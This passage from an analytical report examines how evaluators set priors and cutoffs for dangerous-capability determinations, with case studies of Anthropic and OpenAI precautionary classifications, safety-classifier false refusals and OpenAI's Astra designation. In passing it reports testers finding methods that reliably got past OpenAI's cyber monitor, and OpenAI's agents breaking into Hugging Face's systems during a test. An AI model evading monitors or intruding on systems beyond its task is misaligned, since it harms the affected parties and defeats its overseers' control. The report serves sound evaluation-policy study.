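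An evaluator can also miss a dangerous capability without any jump, when the trend has already reached the threshold but a test underestimates the model's capability. Dropping the trend as a precaution then makes a miss more likely, as the earlier reversed case showed.

### Disputed priors

People can dispute a pessimistic prior as well as a reassuring one that presumes safety, so disagreement alone doesn't justify preventing only the reassuring one from deciding the matter. Someone could defend treating them differently by saying that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, but the action cutoff already accounts for that difference.

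The argument also needs some limit on which disputes count, because otherwise one determined critic could disqualify every reassuring prior. Hopster notes that a threat should reach a minimum level of plausibility before precaution applies. A critic who thinks a jump in capability is likely should therefore give some evidence, such as a much larger training run or a break from the trend at a rival company.

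Some supporters of precaution also criticise flat priors. The principle of indifference treats outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows their probabilities. The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that this rule, combined with maximising expected value, leads to the same choices as a leading precautionary principle wherever that principle applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an objection from Sven Ove Hansson, who calls it a "tuxedo fallacy" to treat a poorly understood situation as if it were a casino with known odds. The invented probabilities give an illusion of control. By this standard, an evaluator who has no idea how capable a model is should say so rather than use a flat prior, which commits the evaluator to a definite probability of 63%, or of 92% if the prior is flat in hours.

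### Caution in the costs

Even if all three premises were true, they might not support the conclusion. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about where concern for bad consequences should enter an expert's judgement.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements. Because no hypothesis is ever completely proven, scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In this report's terms, accepting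 that hypothesis was a rule-out for which a miss would have been catastrophic.

One objection is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide whether to accept it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence for that probability is good enough.

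Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might use it to inoculate children and a vet to inoculate pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a single declaration of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard would give the wrong answer for every less serious use. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each judge how bad a mistake would be.

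A developer also makes several decisions about the same model. Suppose the evaluator reports a 7% chance that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. For public release, where a miss might be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 4.8% and the developer should hold the model back. For use by fifty vetted security researchers, a miss might be only five times as bad, so the cutoff is 17% and the developer can go ahead. If the evaluator had used the pessimistic prior and reported 57%, the developer would have blocked both uses without knowing that most of that figure came from the evaluator's caution.

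Jeffrey admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probability, and he counted Rudner's reply among its most serious problems. He also accepted that in industrial quality control the context often makes clear which action will follow from accepting a hypothesis. This is partly true of capability determinations, because a safety framework usually specifies which safeguards a crossed threshold requires. Rudner's account therefore fits the determination, where somebody has to say "crossed" or "not crossed", while Jeffrey's fits the probability on which the determination is based. An evaluator can satisfy both accounts by publishing the probability and the cutoff separately.

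### Counting caution twice

The worked example shows how much it matters if the harm of a miss is counted twice, once in a pessimistic prior and again in a low action cutoff. It assumes that the trend prior is the evaluator's honest belief. The table lists the minimum readings found earlier for a cost ratio of 10 to 1, and the ratio that would have produced the same decisions under the trend prior.

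| Prior, with a stated cost ratio of 10 to 1 | Lowest reading that leads to "crossed" | Equivalent cost ratio under the trend prior |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | +0.89 | 10 to 1 |
| Flat | −2.00 | about 120 to 1 |
| Pessimistic | −3.61 | about 740 to 1 |

An evaluator who says a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but uses the pessimistic prior, acts like someone who believes the trend and thinks a miss is 740 times as bad. That may be the right ratio for a biological weapon. If so, the evaluator should state it and defend it, because people who would accept 10 to 1 might reject 740 to 1 if they saw it.

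Combining a pessimistic prior with a low cutoff double counts the consequences of error only if the prior is pessimistic because of those consequences. An evaluator who has good evidence that the model is near the threshold, perhaps from an early version or a rival's similar model, should centre the prior there and still apply the low cutoff.

### Choices hidden in the evidence

Keeping the consequences of error separate from probabilities is harder than Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests. The philosopher Carl Hempel applied his idea of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, to the final decision. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas extends the idea, arguing that scientists take such risks much earlier, when they choose a method, classify ambiguous data or pick a background assumption. The people who receive the final probability usually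 don't see those choices, so they can't correct for them.

Douglas's main case is a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily, in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists have examined the female rats' liver slides at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 a panel of seven, using new standards meant to make classification clearer, could not agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote. The more borderline growths a pathologist calls harmless rather than cancerous, the safer dioxin will look. Hiding the doses from the pathologists didn't fully work, because the livers from the two higher doses showed obvious poisoning.

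The choice of background assumption mattered even more. Toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose, below which it causes no cancer. Rats on the lowest dose had no clear excess of tumours, but with only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

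Evaluators of AI models make similar choices when they decide how to score cheating attempts or which period's trend to extend. Someone who receives only a final probability of 7% cannot tell how the evaluator made these choices. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion on related grounds, arguing that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

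This gives limited support for putting caution into the probabilities. Douglas agrees with Hempel that wanting something to be true is no evidence for it, and the same goes for fearing it. The consequences of an error may help an evaluator choose between two doubling times that fit the data about equally well, but they can't justify a prior that the evaluator thinks is wrong.

Cautious choices also multiply. If an evaluator settles three open questions cautiously and each choice doubles the estimated odds that the model has crossed the threshold, a probability of 7% becomes 38%. The decision-maker may then apply a cutoff of 9.1% without knowing that the evaluator has already been cautious three times. METR's practice of publishing its estimate under each scoring rule is better because it lets readers see how much each choice matters.

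### Replies from supporters of a cautious prior

Supporters of a flat or pessimistic prior can reply that nobody knows whether an undetected biological capability would be 10 times as bad as a needless delay or 1,000 times. But this uncertainty already lowers the cutoff. If the two figures are equally likely, the average is 505, and the cutoff is about 0.2%. The reply is stronger where people can't agree even on rough probabilities for how bad the harm would be, or on how to compare deaths with lost benefits. Changing the prior doesn't resolve those disagreements, though, and it hides them in a number that is supposed to be about the model.

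A more practical reply is that a developer who chooses the prior has a conflict of interest. The developer benefits from a finding of "not crossed" and can reach it by basing the prior on a narrow trend or a convenient period. A rule imposing a pessimistic prior would remove that option, but the developer could still choose the test, the scoring rule and the cost ratio. Having someone else choose the prior, or requiring the developer to publish it before testing begins, addresses the conflict of interest more directly and lets the prior stay accurate.

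*Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, a paper on medical decisions, defends three precautionary principles about belief. It recommends against using precaution as a decision rule, because an earlier proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson purports to show that such a rule is incoherent. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* rejects some premises of Peterson's proof and argues that precaution can guide actions. If that is right, there is less reason to apply precaution to beliefs instead of actions.

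Building caution into the prior can also make warnings less informative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that giving extra weight to alarming evidence will distort people's picture of the world over time. Others answer that regulators, unlike ordinary scientists, mainly want to avoid harm and can accept more false positives. But AI evaluators also use past determinations to improve their forecasts. If a pessimistic prior leads them to give most models a more than 50% chance of having crossed a threshold, and few turn out to have crossed it, they will find it harder to tell a real warning from a routine one.

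Correcting a known bias is different from adding caution. *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, an economics working paper, argues that formal models of choice are generally too optimistic, especially when people understand the problem poorly. A trend prior that leaves out breaks in the trend is an example. The prior should allow for breaks because doing so makes the forecast more accurate, and the evaluator can check the size of the adjustment against past models.

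### Guarding against the worst prior

An evaluator who can't settle on one prior could choose a rule that works tolerably under all of them. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the most extreme version, the minimax rule, which minimises the largest possible average loss. Jeffrey explains that, under weak conditions, this is the same as using the least favourable prior, the one that is worst for the decision-maker.

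Suppose every model is either at −2, where the trend predicts, or at +0.5, just over the threshold, and nobody knows how common the second kind, called breaks, is. If a missed crossing counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the minimax rule for the worked example's test is to declare the threshold crossed at readings above about −1.98. Its expected loss per 100 models is equivalent to about 49 false alarms, however many of the models are breaks. With the trend prior, the expected loss is 33 if 5 in 100 models are breaks, but about 170 if 28 in 100 are.

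The minimax limit is almost the same as the flat prior's limit of −2.00. This match may be the best argument for a flat prior, but it is a coincidence. If the breaks landed at +2, the minimax limit would be about −1.

Under the least favourable prior here, breaks occur in 28% of models. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the figure would be 23%, even though the models would be the same. Jeffrey objected that minimax treats the world as if it responded in this way to people's likes and dislikes. He still thought extreme caution was right in some situations, but said that nobody had explained which ones.

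Robust Bayesian methods are less extreme because they consider only a set of plausible priors. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) lists one such rule, Γ-maximin, among the formal versions of precaution. It compares the worst expected result of each action over the set. Let P_high and P_low be the highest and lowest posterior probabilities that the plausible priors give. The rule is then to declare the threshold crossed when

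P_high × C_miss > (1 − P_low) × C_false

Suppose evaluators agree that between 5% and 20% of models break from the trend by about 1.5 doublings. For the worked example's test result, the probability of crossing is then between 3.7% and 11%. If a missed crossing counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the worst expected loss is 1.1 for declaring the threshold not crossed and 0.96 for declaring it crossed. Under the rule, evaluators would therefore declare it crossed, while an evaluator who settled on a 10% break rate would declare it not crossed.

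This is a better way to be cautious than a pessimistic prior because it uses the actual range of disagreement. But the answer then depends heavily on that range. If the highest plausible frequency of breaks were 15% instead of 20%, the worst expected loss from "not crossed" would fall to 0.91, and the answer would be "not crossed". Including the pessimistic prior in the set would raise that loss to 5.7, and that prior alone would determine the answer. People who disagreed about the prior might therefore end up disagreeing about which priors to include.

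A decision rule can be cautious even when the probabilities are not in doubt. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unclear probabilities, which motivates Γ-maximin, from risk avoidance, which gives more weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are precise. It argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. A risk-avoiding developer could agree that the probability is 7% and still give it as much weight in the decision as 15%. This is more transparent than reporting 15%, but it also lowers the effective cutoff, so it should not be combined with a cutoff already lowered for the same reason.

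### When precaution is reasonable

The simplest precautionary rule is maximin, under which we choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Applying it to every decision gives silly results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, with one worth 15 or 5. Under maximin we would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

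The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maximin to situations that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. Determinations about AI meet some of them better than others:

| Gardiner's condition | Application to a determination |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | Partly met. The trend gives some information, but the record is too short to show how often models break from it |
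| Decision-makers care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum | Plausible for a delay of weeks, doubtful for a long restriction on a useful model |
| The rejected options have unacceptable possible outcomes | Met for mass-casualty weapons, less clearly for a modest increase in cyber ability |
| The outcomes are realistic | Depends on the test and on evidence of a jump |

The conditions for using maximin fit best when a test gives an alarming result for a biological or severe cyber threshold and the evaluators can get better evidence soon. They fit poorly when a model scores well below the threshold and nobody has a specific reason for concern. Even where the conditions fit, maximin ignores probabilities, so it doesn't support any particular prior.

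*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures the central cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better, though nobody can rank them from weak to strong. Developers also have various precautionary practices. They can repeat a test, limit access or monitor use more closely without taking a view on the best prior.

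Daniel Steel, another philosopher, adds a requirement of proportionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a precautionary principle must not recommend a measure that it also recommends against. Efficiency means that decision-makers should choose the least costly of the consistent measures. A pessimistic prior does badly on efficiency because, in the earlier comparison, it stopped 86% of models that were two doublings short of the threshold. A month of restricted access while evaluators run a second test would be much less burdensome than a long restriction and might protect people nearly as well.

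The consistency of precaution is harder to judge. In his best-known objection, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a principle demanding action against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment would forbid every option, because regulation carries such risks too. For example, if a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, attackers may find those flaws first. By the same logic, an evaluator who is pessimistic about what the model can do should also be pessimistic about what happens without it.

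Defenders of the principle usually answer that Sunstein attacked a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Steel looked at cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that regulators had often imposed no rule, or only a mild and easily reversible one, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. He concluded that delay was the more common and more serious mistake. His evidence about how regulators behave is useful, but it comes mostly from chemicals and pollution, and withholding a general-purpose AI model may cost far more than requiring a warning label.

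Sunstein's objection counts against putting the caution in the prior, because a prior for the model's capability can only make people more worried about the model, whereas a comparison of harms can include the harm of withholding it. The objection doesn't defeat precaution that is limited to catastrophic harm, and Sunstein has proposed a principle of that kind.

### The comparison with drug trials

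Medicine seems to offer a precedent for a pessimistic prior. A drug company has to show that its product works, and statisticians can make this harder with a *sceptical prior*, which is centred on no benefit and treats a large benefit as unlikely. If a trial finds a benefit two standard errors above zero, a flat prior gives about a 98% probability that the drug works. A sceptical prior whose standard deviation equals the trial's standard error gives 92%. If approval required 97.5%, the company would need a result of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.

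An AI developer usually wants to show that its model is below a threshold. A trend prior that predicts this result helps the developer. In the worked example, it makes the claim 97.7% probable before any test. Someone who approves of sceptical priors for drug companies' claims might expect the equivalent for AI companies' claims, which would be a pessimistic prior.

A sceptical prior in medicine usually agrees with experience. Many promising treatments turn out to have little or no effect, so a prior centred on no benefit is itself a kind of trend-based prior. In AI, past experience can instead support the developer's claim. When the trend is well below the threshold, adopting a pessimistic prior means disregarding the kind of evidence that justifies scepticism in medicine.

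Drug companies can also overcome a sceptical prior by enrolling more patients. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error, which raises the probability from 92% to over 99.9% for the same measured benefit. AI evaluators often can't collect enough extra data to do this, because long tasks are scarce and rare harmful outputs can take tens of thousands of prompts to rule out. If nobody has the data to overcome a pessimistic prior, it would work as a ban regardless of the model's capabilities.

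The claims differ as well, since a trial of a drug's benefit tests whether the drug does something useful, while a rule-out tests whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. The rule-out is closer to Rudner's example of the toxic ingredient. Toxicologists typically handle such questions with a safety margin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they take an exposure that was acceptable in animals and usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for people, without claiming that the substance is 100 times as toxic to humans.

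Evaluators could do the same by setting a limit below the capability threshold. In the worked example, a margin of one doubling would put the limit at 20 hours instead of 40, and the probability that the model's horizon exceeds 20 hours is 39% even with the trend prior. The margin is another form of caution, so evaluators would have to account for it when they set the cutoff. But critics could argue about the margin's size directly, and the reported chance that the model exceeds 40 hours would still be 7%.

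## What false alarms cost

A safety margin, like a pessimistic prior, makes evaluators stop more models that are below the threshold. In the worked example, each of these false alarms counted as 1 and each miss as 10 or 20, but those numbers don't describe the harm a false alarm does. Since 2025, developers have applied stronger safeguards to several models without being sure the models needed them, and the developers' published records give some idea of that harm.

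A false alarm is a mistake about a whole model, while a *false refusal* happens when a filter blocks a single harmless request. Filters cause some false refusals even when the determination was right, but then they also stop dangerous requests. After a false alarm, users put up with false refusals for very little gain in safety.

### Three precautionary classifications

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company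 had started preparing the safeguards because it thought the pace of progress might soon make this impossible to show. The company said it might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High in biology, the category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over it. It trained the agent to withhold detailed practical help with risky biology, monitored all of its traffic and began building an access programme for vetted researchers. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit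 that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber attack. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it was the first model to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. It completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level, but the results did not show that it had. The company sent some risky requests to a less capable model and asked people who often used advanced cyber functions to verify their identity.

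In both biological cases, the trend made the developer more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI treated the run of improvements as a reason to stop relying on the earlier clearance, although they could have argued that each new model was only slightly better than one they had already cleared.

### Computing costs and false refusals

Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse of Opus 4 was a set of smaller models that check requests and answers for weapons-related content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

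Both the share of traffic flagged and the extra computing required have since fallen sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that runs a light check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. It used a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate design, which had used about 50% more than the previous generation. Starting from the 2025 figure of 23.7%, that implies an overhead of a little under 1%. Protection did not weaken. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found one method that made the model answer all eight forbidden test questions in full detail.

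Most of the remaining refusals could still be mistakes. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches all the dangerous ones. If it flags 0.05% of traffic, it will flag five exchanges in 10,000, and four of those five will be harmless.

Refusals also affect users unevenly, because most people never ask an AI model about virology. If biologists account for 1% of the traffic and nearly all of the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks about 5% of their requests. At the older rate of 0.38%, it would block about 38%. Anthropic exempts some users from the filters, but researchers who can't get an exemption may have a much larger share of their requests blocked than the average suggests.

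### Defenders who lose a tool

Filtering is harder in cyber security because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI tested its cyber monitor on deliberately difficult cases, and only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. The biology monitor for ChatGPT agent did better on its own difficult cases, where 65% of what it flagged was risky. These figures don't show how often the monitors are wrong in everyday use. OpenAI accepted that they would sometimes block safe work because it wanted to catch as many dangerous requests as possible.

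OpenAI warned developers and security professionals that its safeguards might affect them while it adjusted the filters. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, advises programmers whose harmless requests have set off the cyber filter. The post suggests that the problem reached ordinary users, but doesn't show how many.

Blocking defensive work can make people less safe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open and closed software so that it could report them to the makers. A filter that blocks such work does the kind of harm Sunstein had in mind when he objected to precaution. False refusals also create work for the people who review flagged accounts. OpenAI listed this among its remaining risks because reviewing many harmless cases can delay finding a real attacker.

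OpenAI tried to limit these losses by giving vetted users more of the model's abilities through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and by offering its security agent free to some open-source projects. Such programmes probably work better for large security teams than for volunteers who maintain small projects and have no time to apply.

### Were they false alarms?

ChatGPT agent is the most likely false alarm of the three. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, concludes that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI, agreed except on tasks that involve combining many sources. On ten hard questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that the agent could greatly help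 graduate students but that beginners would still need practical laboratory skills. They also thought its errors could set back someone with a little experience by months.

The best direct evidence on models of that period is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

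Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. On that result alone, the biological classifications look like false alarms.

Other results from the trial are less reassuring. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

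There are several reasons why the trial can't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold:

- Far fewer people finished than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.
- The participants were mostly undergraduates, and many used the models poorly. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker might get more out of the same model, and OpenAI was also worried about help for experts.
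- Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. AI might help more or less with those parts.

The developers' thresholds also don't specify how much help is too much. If it means doubling the chance of success on a typical task, the combined model's estimate and interval imply about a 14% chance that the developers' models did this. That is above the 9.1% cutoff that applies when a missed danger is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so a cautious evaluator could still declare the threshold crossed after reading the trial. Nobody had these results in the summer of 2025, and the uncertainty was greater then, so the classifications may have been good decisions even if they were false alarms.

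The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex is more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested it for OpenAI, found that it couldn't solve any challenge in a demanding set of multi-stage attacks, but it did find new bugs in real software. If it fell short of High, it was probably by only a few months of progress, because OpenAI assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

When capabilities are rising, a false alarm often means that the developer introduces safeguards it would have needed later anyway. If capabilities double every four months, safeguards introduced for a model two doublings below the threshold are about eight months early. Acting early also lets the developer test and improve the safeguards before it has to depend on them, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons for doing so with Opus 4.

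### A warning that proved right

A developer can keep investigating after a precautionary declaration, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level. Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a single file was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer.

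OpenAI made the Critical designation on 1 September, so the first warning was correct by its later judgement. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement, because one route to Critical requires success against many critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. But the evidence is much more direct than the test scores used to classify GPT-5.3-Codex.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as a precaution, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored, and admitted that the security changes had caused "great cost and delays" to research.

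The determination accounts for only part of this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI was tightening its controls partly because of that incident, and would have taken on much of the burden even if Astra had been well below Critical.

The release came with further restrictions. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers the most advanced functions first and extend them to more defenders later. It expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If Astra had been a false alarm, its users would have faced these restrictions and interruptions because of a danger that didn't exist.

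### Why false alarms are hard to count

Once safeguards are in place, a false alarm and a correct warning can look the same. If nobody builds a weapon with a filtered model, the filter may have prevented it, or the model may never have been capable of helping. A miss is more likely to be discovered, because an attack leaves victims and evidence. Records of past mistakes may therefore contain more misses than false alarms even if false alarms are more common.

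Developers also have little reason to settle old cases. At best, further tests of a model would let them remove safeguards, and by then a stronger model has usually replaced it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the model as High in biology as a precaution and again acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence. By February 2026, the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex described the High biological label as usual for recent models, though OpenAI had not reported resolving its original doubt.

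Independent researchers can't easily resolve it either, because the safeguards hide the ability they would need to measure. Hong and colleagues could run their trial only because they had models without the filters, and even that trial was too small to resolve it.

False refusals are much easier to count. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on real traffic to see what it would flag, and a developer can have experts check a sample of the flagged exchanges. But these checks only measure how well the filter recognises dangerous requests, not whether the model could have helped the people who made them.

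### Lost credibility and looser rules

Frequent false alarms could also lead people to take warnings less seriously or ignore them altogether. In the worked example, if 5 models in 100 have crossed the threshold, a declaration of "crossed" is right about 44% of the time with the trend prior. It is right about 9% of the time with the flat prior and 6% with the pessimistic prior, so either of these would produce nine or more false warnings for each correct one.

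There is little evidence that this has happened with AI, but there are signs of confusion about what the warnings mean. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" the High level, whereas the system card says only that the company could not rule out that level. Someone who remembers Altman's version will think OpenAI was wrong if the model turns out to be weaker. Developers can reduce this risk by describing a precautionary classification as uncertain every time they mention it.

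Developers may also be tempted to weaken rules that are burdensome to follow. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the company for changing an earlier commitment around the time it introduced ASL-3. OpenAI announced in the GPT-5.3-Codex card a narrower reading of when its framework requires safeguards for internal use. The timing is consistent with developers loosening rules once they start to constrain them, but it doesn't prove that false alarms were the cause. Developers would face the same temptation after a correct determination, because it triggers the same obligations.

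### From a filter to a halt

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what the developer has to do after declaring that a threshold has been crossed. A narrow filter may inconvenience about one user in two thousand, while a halt to training delays everyone's work on the model.

In the worked example, the harm of a false alarm determines whether the two priors lead to different determinations. The model has a 7% chance of having crossed the threshold with the trend prior and 63% with the flat prior, and the harm of a miss is 10. If the harm of a false alarm is 0.1, which might represent a cheap filter, the action cutoff is 1%, and both priors lead to a determination of "crossed". If it is 5, which might represent a long halt, the cutoff is 33%, and only the flat prior leads to that determination.

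The same calculation over 100 models, of which 5 have jumped just over the threshold, gives these total losses:

| Harm of one false alarm (a miss is 10) | Total loss with the trend prior | Total loss with the flat prior | Share of jumps above which the flat prior does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 | about 6% |
| 1 | 33 | 50 | just under 8% |
| 5 | 49 | 98 | about 11% |

Using a flat prior when the trend prior would have been better adds less than 1 to the total loss if the response is the filter, and about 50 if it is the long halt. The usual complaint about flat priors is that they stop too many harmless models. That complaint is therefore weak when stopping a model only means adding a good filter, but strong when it means halting training or keeping a useful model from the public. Someone who wants to impose a halt should have better evidence than a flat prior and one noisy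 test.

The table assumes that the filter prevents all the harm of a miss, but real filters don't. OpenAI's testers found six methods that reliably got past the cyber monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK's AISI developed another in about 10 hours. If a filter prevents only half the harm, its cutoff rises to about 2%, so it is still worth having in the example. Preventing the other half may require a halt as well. At a cost of 5, adding the halt is justified only if the probability is above 50%, so the evaluators would still disagree about it even though they agree about the filter.

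Low-burden precautions also have to be reversible in practice. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and it could lift them only by showing this. If dangerous capabilities keep getting harder to rule out, a precaution adopted for a month may last for as long as the developer offers the model. A filter with few false refusals might still do little harm after a year, but a year is a long time to keep security researchers from their best tool.

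## Who should bear the burden of proof

If a precaution can stay in place until someone rules out the danger, it matters a lot who has to do so. "Burden of proof" covers three separate questions: who has to produce evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and how strong the proof has to be.

Courts often decide separately who must prove a claim, who must supply evidence, and how strong the proof must be. Someone who sues over a faulty ladder has to show that the claim is more probable than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The manufacturer may still have to hand over its inspection records, because nobody else has them. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard.

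The developer is the obvious party to produce evidence for a dangerous-capability determination, regardless of which side should lose when the tests are unclear. The developer has the training records and the version of the model without safety filters, and outsiders can't run the important tests without its permission.

Who bears the burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is high. Suppose that party has to show that its claim is at least 91% probable. Any probability of crossing between 9% and 91% then leads to a finding of "crossed" if the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, and "not crossed" if critics have to show that it is above. In the earlier worked example, the flat prior gave 63% and the pessimistic prior 57%, so who bears the burden would decide both cases. The trend prior gave 7%, which leads to "not crossed" either way.

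Evaluators who use the action cutoff have already decided who loses if the proof falls short and how strong the proof must be. With a cutoff of 9.1%, the developer needs to show that the model is about 91% likely to be below the threshold. Evaluators still have to decide who produces the evidence and who chooses the prior.

### The prior as a presumption

A presumption is something a court assumes until someone shows otherwise. A trend prior that predicts "below" works as a presumption in the developer's favour, and in the worked example it would clear the model without any test. The pessimistic prior works against the developer, much as a sceptical prior works against a drug company.

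A prior can be harder to overcome than a legal presumption. In some courts, a presumption disappears once the other side has produced enough evidence to dispute it, whereas a prior keeps its weight however much evidence there is. This is how a test that gave 63% on its own ended up at 7% when combined with the prior.

The prior also affects how much a developer gains from testing well. The table uses the worked example's priors and the 10-to-1 cutoff, and varies only the test's standard error.

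| Standard error of the test, in doublings | Trend prior: chance of clearing a model that has jumped to +0.5 | Pessimistic prior: chance of stopping a harmless model at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |

With the trend prior, a worse test makes clearance more likely for a model whose capabilities have jumped above the trend, so a developer that mainly wants clearance has no reason to pay for a better test. With the pessimistic prior, the developer can get a harmless model cleared only by testing it well. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, even if the pessimistic prior is inaccurate. But the incentive doesn't help when no better test exists, which is sometimes the case because long tasks are scarce.

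### The written rules

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from May 2025 and still applied when the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month and had reached version 3.4 by July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The table compares these policies with the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

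| Rules | If the evidence is inconclusive | Use of forecasts and trends |
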